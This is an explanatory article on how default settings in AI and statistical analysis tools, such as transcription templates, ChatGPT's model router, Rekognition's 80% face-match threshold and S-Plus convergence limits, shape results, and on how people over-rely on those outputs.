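# Default settings in AI analysis tools and over-trust in their outputs

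## What default settings and over-reliance are

An AI analysis tool is software that uses a trained model to turn raw data into a finding, label, summary or report. The data may be a recording, image, document or table. Hospitals use such tools to read scans, and offices use them to summarise meetings. Every tool has settings, many of which its users never look at, and produces an output that someone must decide whether to believe.

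### From a recorded interview to a case file

British social work is a useful place to observe this because councils there adopted AI transcription tools quickly. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that one tool alone was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the think tank where Parker works, consulted 39 social workers about these tools. One of them used a tool to summarise a conversation with a client, and the summary indicated suicidal ideation. The client had "at no point" talked about it, the worker said in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The worker checked the summary and caught the mistake before it reached the case note.

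The magazine does not name the tool or its settings. If nobody had changed the settings and a busier worker had filed the summary unread, a manager who opened the file a week later would have found a suicide risk on record and might have sent someone to the client's home. An error can enter at any of the five stages between the conversation and that visit (raw data, settings, processing, output and acceptance).

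The recording is the raw data. If the microphone misses half of a quiet client's sentence, no later stage can recover the missing words. Some of the workers used the tools to take notes while travelling between appointments, and these recordings presumably contain the worker's memory of a visit rather than the visit itself.

The settings are the language, the length of the summary, and the template with its headings. If a default template has a heading for risk to life, a model may write something under it even if the client never raised the subject. Nobody knows if that happened in the real case, but a setting can cause this kind of error while every other part works as designed.

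During processing, the model turns sound into words and words into a summary. The false suicidal ideation arose at this stage, whatever triggered it. Processing errors can also be much subtler. Social Work Today describes a study of long-term care records in which some models consistently played down women's health needs compared with men's. A worker who would immediately spot an invented suicide risk might read a hundred such summaries without noticing anything. Parker makes much the same point about gender bias in general.

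The form of an AI tool's output can mislead readers even where its content is defensible. Several workers found the generated documents "very academic and very formal". A rambling remark rewritten to read like a professional assessment can be taken more seriously than it was when spoken.

In the last stage, acceptance, a person takes the output as true and uses it. The invented ideation was caught at this stage, but other errors got through. One social worker described a child's file that contained wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat because a colleague had not proofread it properly.

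### Who sets a default

A default setting is the value a tool uses when nobody chooses another, but three different people may have had the chance to choose. The vendor ships the tool with a summary template. An administrator at the local authority may replace it with the authority's own, and every social worker there then starts from that template. A worker may also save a personal preference, which applies to each later recording until the worker changes it, even if the worker has long forgotten it.

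So a template that the administrator chose deliberately can be a default for everyone else. To find out why a tool ran on a particular value, one has to ask whose default it was. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, divides the causes of misplaced reliance in a similar way, among users, technical design and organisations, though its framework is about automation generally rather than settings.

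Many defaults are thresholds, the scores above which a tool reports a match or a positive finding. For example, a tool might scan transcripts for signs of self-harm and score each passage from 0 to 1. It would flag a passage that scores 0.6 if the threshold were 0.5, but not if it were 0.7. At the higher threshold, a reader who sees only flags would not learn that the passage scored 0.6.

In an automatic mode, the tool picks the model, method or parameters for each task. This mode may be the default, or a user may switch it on. A user could look up a fixed default once, but the settings chosen by an automatic mode can change from one recording to the next, so two summaries made on the same afternoon may come from different models.

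### Trusting too much and relying too much

Over-trust is the belief that an output is more reliable than it is, while over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting outputs that are wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress this distinction in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model has over-relied on it, whether or not they trust the model. Trust makes reliance more likely, but so do a heavy workload and wanting to finish for the day.

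Trust and reliance can differ. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants reported lower average trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. A survey of how much people trust a tool is therefore a poor guide to how often they will accept its mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach the same view in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* after reviewing 22 experiments.

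Measuring the behaviour takes two rates:

- Over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Under-reliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

Over-reliance needs to be measured together with under-reliance, because a reader who rejects every output has an over-reliance rate of zero but also rejects all the correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) requires tests of AI use to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts accepting an AI-written draft with errors as over-reliance and rejecting one without errors as under-reliance.

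Now take a tool that produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong, and give them to four readers.

| Reader | Correct outputs accepted (of 90) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) | Agreement with the tool | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben | 80 | 10 | 90% | 100% | 11% |
| Carla | 90 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| David | 45 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

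Anna and Ben agree with the tool equally often, but Anna makes no mistakes, while Ben accepts every error and rejects ten good outputs. Carla accepts everything without looking and still makes fewer mistakes than Ben. David decides by flipping a coin, so he agrees with the tool only half the time, which could be mistaken for healthy scepticism.

A little algebra shows how uninformative the agreement figure is. Write O for over-reliance and U for under-reliance. For this tool,

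agreement = 0.9 × (1 − U) + 0.1 × O

If agreement is 0.9, the equation reduces to O = 9U, so over-reliance can be anywhere from 0% to 100%, as long as under-reliance is one ninth of it. High agreement is evidence of over-reliance only when it exceeds the tool's accuracy. Only 90 of these 100 outputs are correct, so a reader who accepts 95 must have accepted at least five of the ten wrong ones, which puts over-reliance at 50% or more. Drawing that conclusion requires knowing the tool's accuracy, which agreement figures do not include.

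### Rival definitions

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists three tests for excessive reliance from the literature. The first is whether people accept the system's suggestions more often than the system is correct. The second is whether they accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. The third and strictest compares how often they accept wrong suggestions when they would have been right without help with how often they accept correct suggestions when they would have been wrong.

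These tests can give different results on the same data. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 questions, in which the model answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. When people saw the model's two top candidate answers, they adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If every question counts equally, people accepted about 67% of suggestions from a model that was right 38% of the time, which fails the accuracy test badly. But they accepted wrong suggestions less often than correct ones, so the other comparison shows no over-reliance. The over-reliance rate of 61% describes what happened better than either test result. It should not be applied to everyday use, though, because the experimenters chose these questions for the model's low confidence on them.

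*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found a lower over-reliance rate of 1.7%, with under-reliance at 3.9%. The teams may well have been more careful, but most of the gap could come from the study's definition, which counts over-reliance only when people who already had the right answer gave it up for a wrong one. Even by that definition, the rate rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed with each other on a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis found the field evenly split on how to measure over-reliance. Ten of their 22 experiments simply counted the wrong advice people accepted, ten used measures that depend on the person's initial answer, and two used a third scheme based on the technology's influence on the person.

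Measures that start from a person's initial answer can distinguish someone the tool misled from someone who would have made the same mistake unaided, which the plain rate cannot do. However, they require an initial answer. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments made their own decision before seeing the advice, but a social worker with an AI summary has usually not written their own first, and a manager reading the file was not present for what it describes. For analysis tools, the plain rate is therefore mostly the only measure available.

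It also has a weakness, because someone must decide what counts as one output. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that text from a language model can be partly correct. A twelve-sentence summary with one false sentence can be counted as one wrong output or as eleven correct outputs and one wrong one, and the choice changes both rates.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the tool fails to flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on something the tool gets wrong. A worker who acted on the invented suicidal ideation would have made a commission error. If the client had spoken of suicide and the summary had left it out, a worker who relied on the summary would have made an omission error. That error would probably have been harder to catch,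 because there would have been no odd sentence to query.

The idea comes from aviation research in the 1990s, when computers were taking over cockpit work such as navigation and fault detection. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots using airline-style automation in simulated flights. They used the term for the errors people make when they treat a computer's prompts as a "heuristic replacement" for searching out information and thinking it through. For example, a pilot might read the computer's message instead of checking the instruments.

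*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test of whether the computer causes people to miss problems they would otherwise catch. Eighty students flew a simplified simulator in which they tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons at points on a map. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka's team had told these students that the aid could err and that the other instruments were always accurate.

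Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without any aid missed 0.18. Of the six wrong instructions, students followed 3.92 on average, an over-reliance rate of about 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. But students with the aid also responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it. A tool can raise the total score while creating errors that would rarely have occurred without it.

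In questionnaires after the session, students who had used the aid estimated that it was right around 82% of the time, but it was actually right 94% of the time. On average, they under-trusted the aid and still over-relied on it. Their doubts may have arisen after the button presses, and results from students in a cubicle may not apply to pilots. Still, it is hard to attribute these errors simply to too much trust in the aid.

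Recent reviews conclude that automation bias carries over to AI, though it varies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds evidence of it in medical diagnosis and other AI-assisted decisions. Its size and persistence appear to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. It names professional experience as the most important protection, though experts were far from immune. Because the studies were chosen for their focus on automation bias or over-reliance, the review is better evidence of when the bias occurs than of how common it is.

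Three of those studies found no automation bias, but they did find that people followed advice that matched what they already believed, including ethnic stereotypes in one case. Accepting a wrong output out of prejudice counts towards over-reliance just as accepting one out of haste does.

People resist wrong advice to some extent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but that clinicians agreed with it less often than with correct advice. It is less clear whether fluent language models increase over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible because confident prose can suggest more certainty than is justified, but none of the studies it covers tested the idea directly.

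## Why users leave settings as they find them

A social worker whose authority has installed a summary template will probably never compare it with another one, because the template is already there when the tool opens and the visit starts in five minutes. Researchers call this the default effect, meaning that people are more likely to end up with an option if someone has preselected it for them. Most of the research concerns decisions such as pensions and organ donation, so applying it to AI tools takes some care.

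### Advice, effort and the status quo

One explanation is that people take defaults as advice. In four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) found that policymakers reveal their own attitudes through the defaults they choose, and that people take a default to be the recommended option. This is reasonable, since whoever configured a tool often knows more about it than the person using it.

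If people treat defaults as advice, defaults should have less effect when people distrust whoever set them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Tannenbaum and colleagues that found this. Altmann and colleagues got a similar result in a laboratory experiment, where the strength of the default effect depended on whether the person setting the default had the same interests as the participant, and on how much the participant knew. People have more reason to follow a default when they know less about the decision, and a new user of transcription software knows very little about its settings.

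Another explanation is that changing a setting takes effort. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. After further interventions to separate the possible causes, they concluded that people put off a small bother today even when acting would benefit them later, and that thinking through the savings options was itself an effort.

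The effort that deters users may be mostly that of predicting what a change will do. Moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 takes a second, but working out how that would affect next month's reports could take an afternoon, and most users have no way to start.

The remaining explanation is that people use the default as the reference point for judging other options, so what they would lose by leaving it weighs more than what they would gain. Someone considering a shorter summary template, for example, might notice the headings that would disappear more than the reading time saved. Jachimowicz and colleagues point to an experiment by Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010), who arbitrarily labelled one policy option as the status quo and found that the label made it more attractive. Effort is a poor explanation for that result, because a label does not make an option easier to choose. Advice is harder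 to rule out, because a participant could think that an existing policy must have seemed sensible to someone.

Time pressure can also lead users to keep default settings. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, in which the default had a greater advantage when people had little time to decide. When they had longer, the advantage was trivial or absent. This is a concern for tools sold mainly as a way for busy people to save time, because those users may be less likely to change the settings.

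### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets from 55 studies, with 73,675 participants. Each study compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

The variation between studies matters at least as much as the average. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 datasets, no significant effect in ten, and backfired in two. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the 27-point average does not reliably predict the effect of a particular setting in a particular tool.

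To find out why results varied so much, two trained raters scored each study on how far its design involved advice, effort and the status quo. Defaults that looked like advice or the status quo had larger effects, although the status quo result weakened in one of the checks. Effort made no measurable difference, but hardly any of the pooled studies varied how hard it was to switch, so this may not contradict the Afghan experiment. Outside the laboratory, the difficulty of switching varies a lot. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement. In software, the same setting can be on the first screen or five menus down.

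The average may also be too high, because researchers publish striking results more readily than dull ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

A later reanalysis of a different and wider collection of studies gave much less favourable results. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) covered nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect of all nudges from 0.43 to 0.04. For the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the method. The evidence was inconclusive on whether nudges in that category have any effect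 on average.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes this correction, pointing out that 91% of the published estimates were positive and that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. That assumption implies that many studies in which nudges backfired went unpublished. Such studies may exist, but the data would look the same if most nudges had a small effect in the intended direction and a few had a large one. A method without the symmetry assumption put the average of the positive results at 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

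The estimate of 0.68 is probably too high, and nobody knows by how much. This matters less than it seems, because a large randomised experiment on software can be interpreted without it.

### An experiment with search engines

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 2,354 American desktop users. A browser extension recorded which search engine they used. Before the experiment, 96% of them did most of their searches on Google.

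Some participants had to choose their default search engine and received detailed help in setting it. Only 1.2% of the Google users among them switched to Bing. If inertia alone had kept people on Google, many more of them should have switched when they had to choose.

Another group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After that, they received no further instructions or money and were free to return to Google. Many did, but slowly. Bing's share among those who had accepted was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. Of the people who stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy to. If those answers are right, roughly a fifth of those who accepted were still using Bing two months later out of forgetfulness or laziness.

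In the researchers' model, inattention explains this. The estimated cost of switching is close to zero, and 34% of users are classed as persistently inattentive, meaning they would not switch even if they strongly preferred the alternative. This fits the Afghan result, where the obstacle was also mostly psychological.

Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google's default position works mainly by keeping people from learning what Bing is like. They paid some Google users to use Bing for two weeks, then had them choose freely. Of those who had switched, 33% kept Bing, compared with 1.2% of people who made the same choice without having tried it.

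The same mechanism may well be stronger in analysis tools. People can judge a page of search results in seconds, and they know that other search engines exist. A worker who has seen summaries from only one template doesn't know what another template would have included. This is an extrapolation, however, and the experiment covered only desktop browsers, with participants who were better educated and better off than American adults in general.

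### ChatGPT's automatic switching

The closest thing to a test of default settings in an AI product is a change OpenAI made to ChatGPT for business reasons in August 2025. Until then, users picked a model from a menu. Some were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are slower and more expensive to run. With the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI replaced the menu with a model router, which decides which model answers a request.

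Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% before the change to 7% after it. Among subscribers to the paid Plus plan, the share had risen from 7% to 24% (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*).

After GPT-5 launched, users complained that their preferred models had vanished without warning and that the router was sending their questions to weaker ones, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing (Fortune, 2025). It also brought back an older model for paying users and added manual modes called Fast and Thinking beside the automatic one. Altman still expected that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

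The usage figures are good evidence that the default mattered, because free users are unlikely to have begun preferring slow models in the same week the menu disappeared. But the figures mostly measure the router's behaviour. A person who typed the same questions as before could now count as a user of reasoning models without choosing one. It is also unclear whether a single rerouted question was enough to count someone as a user.

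The figures also came from OpenAI while it was defending the product, and it did not explain how it produced them. OpenAI first cut the number of reasoning requests that paying customers could make, then raised it to 3,000 messages a week. Some of the rise from 7% to 24% among Plus users could therefore come from people who selected Thinking manually because their limit was higher.

None of this measures trust. A free user who waited a minute for an answer may have trusted it more because of the wait, or may have been irritated and skimmed it. At first, many users could not have known which model had replied, because OpenAI did not promise to display it until after the complaints.

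In December 2025 OpenAI reversed the change for most of its users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes a release note dated 11 December, which announced the end of automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan. Their questions now went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. They could still select a reasoning model themselves, which fewer than 1% of free users had done with the old menu.

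OpenAI told Wired that it made the December decision because feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat. A source familiar with the matter told Wired that the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder adds that sending more questions to expensive models added to costs when OpenAI was already spending quickly. These reasons are compatible, and the first two may be the same, but outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered. The decision is also consistent with Platformer's argument in August that companies will push people to the cheapest option whenever they can.

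Few users knew that the router also sent messages showing signs of psychological distress to models better suited to handle them. OpenAI justified dropping this routing by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks.

Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced its retirement for Plus and Pro, except for switches made for safety. In the Business plan, a setting called "Higher intelligence" still controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking on its own. Since October, paying users have had GPT-6 Sol by default and set the amount of thinking with a slider. Free and Go users get a smaller model, Luna, and must select "Think" for harder questions. The release notes call this model GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from the same month, calls it GPT-5.6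 Luna, so even a user who looks up the default may not find out what it is.

The October update automatically moved users whose menu said "Latest" to GPT-6, but left those who had explicitly picked GPT-5.6 Sol on that model.

If a free user who had never changed a setting asked ChatGPT to summarise a long report in November 2025, the router might have sent it to a reasoning model. Another report in January 2026 would have gone to the fast model. If the second summary was worse, the user would have had no reason to suspect the default and might well have blamed the report.

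### When a default is the better choice

Automatic selection can serve people better than choosing every setting themselves. According to The Decoder, most ChatGPT users do not know that there are different models with different abilities, and those who do often cannot tell which one suits a question. These users could not choose well from the old model menu. A router that recognises a hard question and sends it to a stronger model helps them, if it works.

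In health insurance, much can depend on getting the default right. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) studied low-income people in Medicare Part D, the American programme that covers prescription drugs. The programme assigned many of them to a default plan at random, so some got a plan that covered their medicines well and others got one that did not. People with a badly matched plan were hardly more likely to choose another, and their drug consumption fell.

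The researchers see this more as a reason to choose defaults well than to avoid them. A bad default does not prompt people to choose for themselves, so the harm to those who keep it outweighs any gain from those who switch. Allcott and colleagues reach a similar result for search, estimating that making Bing the default on every browser would cost consumers $73 each per year, because many would keep using it despite strongly preferring Google.

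Goldin and Reck (2020) show in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* that whether it is better to set a good default or make people choose depends on why people keep the default. If they keep it because choosing is a real burden, the best default is the one that the fewest people need to change. If they keep it by mistake, it can be better to push them to choose, provided they choose well.

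The usage figures do not show whether ChatGPT's free users ignored reasoning models before August 2025 because they had never heard of them or because they had tried one and disliked the wait. OpenAI's explanation for the December change assumes that they like speed.

The case for defaults in analysis tools is strong where the vendor knows more than the user and wants the same thing. A social worker, for example, should not have to pick an audio format. A default threshold is much harder to justify, because the right value depends on how bad a missed case would be compared with a false alarm, and that differs between a crisis team and an archive. The vendor cannot know how serious each error would be for a particular user, who may not realize that there is anything to decide.

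### AI features that are already on

Some defaults determine whether AI output appears at all. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of AI-related interface changes in 53 apps, starting in September 2024. The sports app Strava added AI comments on people's activities with no way to turn them off. YouTube began dubbing videos automatically, and the researchers found a way to turn dubbing off for individual videos but not for the whole feature. Notion, a program for notes and databases, put an "AI Summary" field into every new database. Users could remove other fields with the usual delete command, but they could only "ignore" this one.

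The examples came from the researchers' own apps, their acquaintances and social media, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such defaults are. The three researchers also object to generative AI on environmental grounds and were looking for pushy design. Even so, the examples were easy to check at the time, though apps change quickly and some may have gained a proper switch since.

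OpenAI's release notes for autumn 2026 describe a feature in its coding tool that predicts the user's next message. It is on by default, but users can turn it off. Computer History, a desktop app feature that sounds more intrusive, is off by default. For new connections to health data, ChatGPT can now by default use the data when relevant without asking each time, although it still asks before sensitive actions. OpenAI justifies this default by saying that more than 70% of its Health users had already chosen it.

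That is a better justification than most defaults get, because it rests on what people chose for themselves. But up to 30% had not chosen the default setting. If new users resemble the old ones, a sizeable minority will start with a permission they would have turned down, and the search experiment suggests that many of them will not change it.

A feature that is on by default also affects people who never see the settings. A colleague who opens a shared Notion database and finds a column of AI summaries could easily assume that whoever built the database chose to include them and checked them, when possibly nobody did either.

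## How one setting changes the result

An unchanged default does little harm if other values would have given much the same result. In the cases below, someone ran the same or similar data under different settings and could see how much the results depended on them.

### The face-matching threshold

Rekognition is an image analysis service from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* explains that the service locates a face in a photo, converts it into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for other faces. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and the default threshold for a match is 80%.

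In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested the service at that default. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for all 535 members of Congress. Rekognition matched 28 of them with somebody else's arrest photo (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

All 28 matches made at the 80% threshold were wrong. The threshold is a minimum score for how similar two faces are, and it does not mean that 80% of matches will be right. The share of correct matches also depends on how often the person being searched for is in the database, and this database apparently held no members of Congress.

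Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. According to The Washington Times (2018), its cloud division said an 80% setting was acceptable for photos of things like hot dogs and chairs. In a later blog post, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Amazon wrote that 80% suited many general uses but not public safety, and that it recommended 99% where accuracy was important. It also reported that in its own test, a search for members of Congress among 850,000 faces at 99% produced no false matches.

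Amazon's point about the setting is fair, but its advice to police had been less clear than its reply suggested. *About-Face*, a timeline by the US watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), begins with a post that Amazon had published with a police client before the ACLU's test. The post's example used a threshold of 85%. Amazon's reply, also a blog post, recommended 99%, while a spokesperson recommended at least 95% the same day.

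Some months later, Gizmodo reported that police in Washington County, Oregon, used no minimum score. Their system, which Amazon had helped design, always returned the five closest faces, however low the scores. The ACLU's supposedly lax setting was therefore stricter than at least one police department's. If each person appears in the database only once, at least four of the five faces are always wrong. Amazon at first defended the practice by saying that people reviewed every lead, then went back to advising 99%.

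The threshold is only part of the calculation, because false matches also increase with the size of the database. The ACLU's test involved 535 × 25,000 comparisons, or about 13.4 million:

28 false matches ÷ 13.4 million comparisons ≈ 2.1 per million

At that rate, a search of 25,000 photos produces 0.05 false matches on average, or one in every 19 searches. A search of 850,000 photos would produce an average of 1.8, whether or not the person the officer was looking for was in the database.

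This calculation assumes that the error rate per comparison stays the same in a larger database and with other photos. Official portraits are much sharper than most stills from a security camera, so the error rate in real searches could easily be higher. The calculation also counts each matched member once, though some may have matched several arrest photos.

The rate of false matches also differed by race. Snow reports that people of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. That is about 11 of the 28 false matches. If all members had faced the same risk, this would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time. At the same rates, a search of 850,000 photos would return an average of roughly 3.5 false matches for a member of colour and 1.4 for any other member.

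Amazon's own test involved about 455 million comparisons and found no false matches. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to three in 455 million, which is still some 300 times lower than the ACLU's. The two tests used different databases, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, though it probably explains most of it. Snow doesn't report similarity scores for the 28 matches, so it is unclear how many of them a 99% threshold would have removed.

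A higher threshold also misses more true matches, and how many more depends on the photos. AWS publishes results from a laboratory that tested Rekognition at a threshold of 95 on sharp, well-lit images of six demographic groups. In every group, the software recognised at least 99.97% of the pairs that showed the same person, so the strict threshold missed very few true matches. It also correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of the pairs that showed different people, which still allows up to 1.2 false matches per million comparisons, or about one per search of 850,000 photos. With blurred or badly lit photos, a strict threshold would miss far more true matches, which is why AWS suggests something like 80 for finding relatives in holiday videos.

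The default threshold for a face match in AWS's software is still 80%. AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, a reference page for developers, gave that figure in August 2026, and AWS's *CompareFaces* gives the same one for comparing faces in two images. For video streams, the software raises any lower value to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*. AWS no longer lets police use face comparison in criminal investigations, but Computer Weekly reports that the moratorium covers only that use. AWS still recommends 99% wherever highly accurate matches are important, so a developer who builds a security application without setting a threshold will get a lower one than AWS recommends for that purpose.

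### A calculation that stopped too early

Some default settings are harder to understand than a threshold. In the 1990s, air pollution researchers relied on one whose effect hardly any of them could have guessed.

Researchers wanted to know whether more people die on days when the air contains more PM10, particles less than 10 micrometres across. The effect is small, and weather and season influence both deaths and pollution. Many researchers therefore used generalized additive models, which estimate the effect of pollution while fitting one flexible curve for temperature and another for the time of year. They usually fitted these models with the gam function in S-Plus, a commercial statistics package. S-Plus was not an AI tool in today's sense, but it also turned raw data into a finding by fitting a model, and its users left the default settings unchanged for much the same reasons.

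The function estimates the pollution effect and both curves in rounds because it cannot calculate them all in a single step. It starts with everything at zero. In each round, it estimates the pollution effect from what the curves leave unexplained, then re-estimates each curve from what the other parts leave unexplained. After each round, it checks how much the overall fit has changed. Under the default settings, it stopped once the change fell below 0.001, or after ten rounds at most.

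A calculation can still be far from finished when its result changes only slightly from one round to the next. Suppose each round removes a tenth of the remaining error. When the error is 10 units, the next round removes one unit and leaves nine. A program set to stop when a round changes the result by one unit will stop nine units from the answer.

Two features of the pollution data made this worse. Pollution rises and falls with the weather and the seasons, so the early rounds attributed to pollution some deaths that were due to weather or season, and later rounds corrected this only gradually. Pollution also explains so few deaths that even a large error in its estimated effect hardly changes the overall fit, which the program checked.

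Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in Time-Series Studies*, used simulation to measure how much the default settings distorted results. They generated 1,000 artificial series of daily deaths, based on data from Pittsburgh, in which deaths rose by a known 0.51% for every 10 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre. They analysed each series with the default settings, with much stricter ones, and with another method that uses a simpler type of curve. They also reanalysed real data from the 90 largest American cities in the same three ways.

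| Method | Stops when the change is below | Maximum rounds | Average error in the simulation | Estimate for 90 cities (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gam, default settings | 0.001 | 10 | +36% | 0.41% (0.05) |
| gam, strict settings | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,000 | +7% | 0.27% (0.05) |
| Simpler curves, strict settings | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,000 | +2% | 0.21% (0.06) |

In a city with 100 deaths a day, the estimate with the default settings is that 100 days with an extra 10 micrograms of PM10 would cause 41 additional deaths. The estimate is 27 with the stricter settings and 21 with the other method.

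Nothing in the default result looked wrong. The estimate was plausible and in the expected direction, its standard error was 0.05, the same as under the strict settings, and the program had met its own stopping criterion. Comparing the result with other studies would not have helped much, because Dominici and colleagues describe using the defaults as standard practice in the field. Several teams using the same program and defaults can get estimates that agree but are all too high.

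Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002) report in *New Problems for an Old Design* that they found the error themselves while testing how much their results depended on details of the model. By then, the US Environmental Protection Agency was reviewing its limits on particles and using estimates from such studies to calculate the risk to the public.

The main conclusion was the same under the default and the strict settings, with a practically 100% probability that pollution increased deaths. Only the estimated size of the effect changed, shrinking by about a third. That difference matters much more to an agency working out how many deaths a stricter limit would prevent than to someone who only wants to know whether particles are harmful.

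The 0.21% estimate should not be treated as the true figure. When Dominici and colleagues let the seasonal curve in the simpler method bend less, that method's estimate rose to 0.31%, and Samet and colleagues warn against calling any one model correct. Good researchers can disagree about how flexible to make a curve. The default result differed from the others because the program had not finished, which is a worse reason than a difference in judgement.

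In a later version, the vendor tightened the defaults to a limit of 10⁻⁷ and a maximum of 30 rounds. According to Samet and colleagues, computers had become fast enough for users to use much stricter settings without losing much time. The old values may have been a sensible compromise on slower machines, though neither article explains who chose them or why.

### Choosing a model and a prompt

Researchers could at least be sure that a finished calculation was better than an unfinished one, but with a language model it is often unclear which settings are better. Someone who uses one to analyse documents has to choose a model and write a prompt, and the service uses default values for any settings they don't specify.

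Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often these choices lead to wrong conclusions. "Hacking" here includes honest mistakes, so the name is slightly misleading. They looked at annotation, in which a model labels texts and a researcher runs statistics on the labels. For example, a model might label each sentence in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and the researcher would test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

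They ran each such test once with human labels and again with a model's labels, and counted the model as wrong if it changed the statistical conclusion. They did this for 2,361 hypotheses based on 37 annotation tasks, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task. It took 13 million labels and 1.4 million regressions. The overall error rate combines three kinds of mistake:

error rate = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) ÷ 2

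The false positive rate is calculated over the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no difference, and the other two rates over those for which they did. For GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the three rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, which gives an error rate of about 31%. The smallest models were wrong about 50% of the time, which by this measure is hardly better than the 53% error rate of labels assigned at random.

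Even when GPT-4o correctly found a difference, it was poor at estimating the size. Only 2.7% of these estimates were within a tenth of the value from human labels.

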